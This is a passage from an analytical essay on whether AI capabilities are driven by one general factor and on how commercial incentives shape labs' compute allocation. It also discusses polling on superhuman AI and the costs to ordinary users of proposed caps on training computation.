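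But Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. With the statistical methods that worked best, three underlying factors predicted the scores slightly better than one. The same was true of the academic benchmarks, so a single score leaves out some information about both kinds of benchmark, not just the economic ones. With other methods, the advantage reversed. The 96 configurations also include the same model at different reasoning settings, so they provide less independent information than 96 separate models would.

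Some of the correlation exists because newer models are better at almost everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a fall from 90% to 77% across 19 models and five benchmarks. A strong common component remains among models of similar age, but a lab with more money can beat its contemporaries at everything even if it has to pay for each skill separately.

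Krakauer also found tentative evidence that models' skills are becoming less correlated. On four benchmarks, the leading component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later group contained four models, too few to confirm a change.

After removing the common component, Krakauer found that most pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. That average is largely a product of the method rather than evidence of a trade-off, because removing the common part from five scores that contribute almost equally to it forces the remaining correlations to average about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Difficult mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic with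 programming, which suggests two partly separate groups of skills.

Creativity may be partly separate too. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a common creativity factor that remained after controlling for reasoning ability. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that studies disagree about the number of factors mainly because they use different models and a limited range of tests. More studies of the same kind may therefore not resolve the disagreement.

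Cases where a lab concentrated on one kind of work are more useful. After removing general capability, Epoch AI found a weaker second component that favored agentic tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had focused on programming agents, and that focus didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows a similar split in the other direction, with a large lead in mathematics and almost no gain on errands.

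Skills probably do transfer, then, but not enough for a lab to improve one and get the rest without further work. To the extent that they don't, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", as Epoch AI puts it. The market would then push labs to keep adding skills that customers will pay for. Those skills could eventually amount to AGI, but labs would skip any that were expensive to teach and that few people would buy.

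A lab could measure the transfer directly by making three copies of a partly trained model and training one further on mathematics, another on errands and the third on a mixture, using the same amount of computation for each. If the mathematics copy improved at errands as much as the errands copy did, the deep explanation would be right. If it hardly improved at errands, theorem proving would offer little to ordinary users.

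### How a lab might divide its computation

An invented lab shows how commercial motives alone can lead to very different choices. It has 100 units of computation to divide between free chat (*f*), business agents (*b*) and research (*r*). Counting *Y* later years in which research pays off, its total revenue is:

2√*f* + 4√*b* + 2*Y*√*r*

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of computation earns less than the one before. Business agents earn twice as much as free chat for the same computation. Research earns nothing this year, but better models increase business revenue in each later year.

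The lab does best when the last unit of computation earns the same in every use. Under this formula, each use should receive computation in proportion to the square of its multiplier. If the lab counts two later years, the multipliers are 2, 4 and 4. Their squares are 4, 16 and 16, so free chat gets 4/36 of the computation, or about 11 units.

| What the lab expects | Free chat | Business agents | Research |
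| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only this year's revenue counts | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Two later years count | 11 | 44 | 44 |
| Two later years count, discounted at 20% a year | 14 | 55 | 32 |
| Four later years count | 5 | 19 | 76 |
| Two later years count, and business prices halve | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Two later years count, and free chat earns 50% more from advertising | 22 | 39 | 39 |

The figures are rounded. In the row with lower business prices, research also gets less computation, because the better models it produces will sell for less too.

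A patient lab that cares only about money can use most of its computation for research, so heavy research spending doesn't show that a lab values AGI for its own sake. The top row also describes a patient lab whose customers won't pay for better models. That lab does little or no research, which is what the weak-pressure argument implies a purely commercial lab would do. The generality argument depends on research increasing later sales, and the longer the lab can wait for those sales, the more research it will do.

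Greg Brockman's instruction to OpenAI staff to count "time-discounted revenue" corresponds to moving from the second row toward the third. That move would shift computation to existing products, though his exception for reasoning models protects some research. The example leaves out competition from rivals, which would raise the research share.

### Whether the public wants superhuman AI

Buying an AI product doesn't show that a person wants labs to build superhuman AI. Canceling one ChatGPT subscription has almost no effect on what OpenAI builds, so people can use ChatGPT every day and still oppose AGI. The market could therefore push labs toward AGI even if most people would vote against it.

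Aguirre writes that "overwhelming majorities of the general public" want slower and more careful development and do not want smarter-than-human AI. His summary doesn't quote the poll questions or give percentages, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. The same sentence describes this AI as replacing people in their jobs, concentrating power and threatening their species, so someone who rejects it could still welcome AI that cured cancer.

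Public support for superhuman AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. "Should companies build AI that could find cures human scientists would miss?" would probably get far more support than "Should companies build AI that is smarter than people and could replace them?", although both describe superhuman AI. The Americans in OpenAI's LifeVal survey put a high value on an assistant that never made mistakes, which would be superhuman in that respect. They were judging a helper under their control, so they could still oppose AI that would take their jobs.

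A more useful poll would specify what the AI could do and who would control it. It would also separate people who never want superhuman AI from those who would accept it once developers had shown it to be safe.

### What limits on training would cost ordinary users

Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation that companies use to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI for medicine, science and education. He concludes in his essay on the Keep the Future Human website that the limits would leave room for "an enormous AI and AI hardware industry".

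If governments stopped labs from training anything stronger than the best models now on sale, ordinary users would lose little at first. OpenAI's cheap Luna model trailed the best ones by about a year, so free users could expect roughly another year of improvement as labs distilled existing models and made them cheaper to run. Labs could also make assistants better at remembering personal details, a common weakness on everyday tasks.

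The loss would grow after that, because a distilled model usually can't do much that its teacher couldn't. A cap on running models could affect people sooner if it were low enough to restrict personal agents, which use far more computation than chat.

A cap could indirectly make free chat better or worse. OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a quarter, and investors who cover those losses in the hope of AGI might stop if a cap ruled it out, which could make free service worse. But a cap would also free up chips now used for research. In the invented lab, ending research altogether would raise free chat from 11 units to 20.

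A cap on model capability might hurt ordinary people more through medicine than through chat. Suppose the cap made chat worse by an amount worth $5 a year to each of a billion users, or $5 billion in all. Suppose also that a more capable model could bring a treatment forward and give a million people an extra healthy year, worth $100,000 each, or $100 billion in all. If the cap had even a 5% chance of preventing this, the expected medical loss would equal the loss from worse chat.

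Whether such a treatment would require a frontier model depends again on how far skills transfer. In the contingent world, specialized systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could keep advancing medicine under a cap on general models. In the deep world, limiting general ability would also hold back medical AI, so Aguirre's plan would slow medical progress more than he expects.

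Erdil and Barnett's analysis suggests that stronger reasoning alone would speed up medicine less than many people hope, because so much of a medical scientist's work requires other skills. But they think broad automation could make the economy grow perhaps ten or more times as fast as it does now. This implies that a cap strict enough to prevent such growth would do more harm outside medicine than within it, by denying ordinary people cheaper goods and services, though it would protect some of them from losing their jobs.

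A cap on training would affect businesses sooner than chat users, because businesses pay the most for better models. The labs might mind the cap less than their customers would. In the example of two labs sharing a $100 billion market, if only one lab stopped investing, its earnings would fall from $40 billion to $30 billion. If a law stopped both from investing, each would earn $50 billion.
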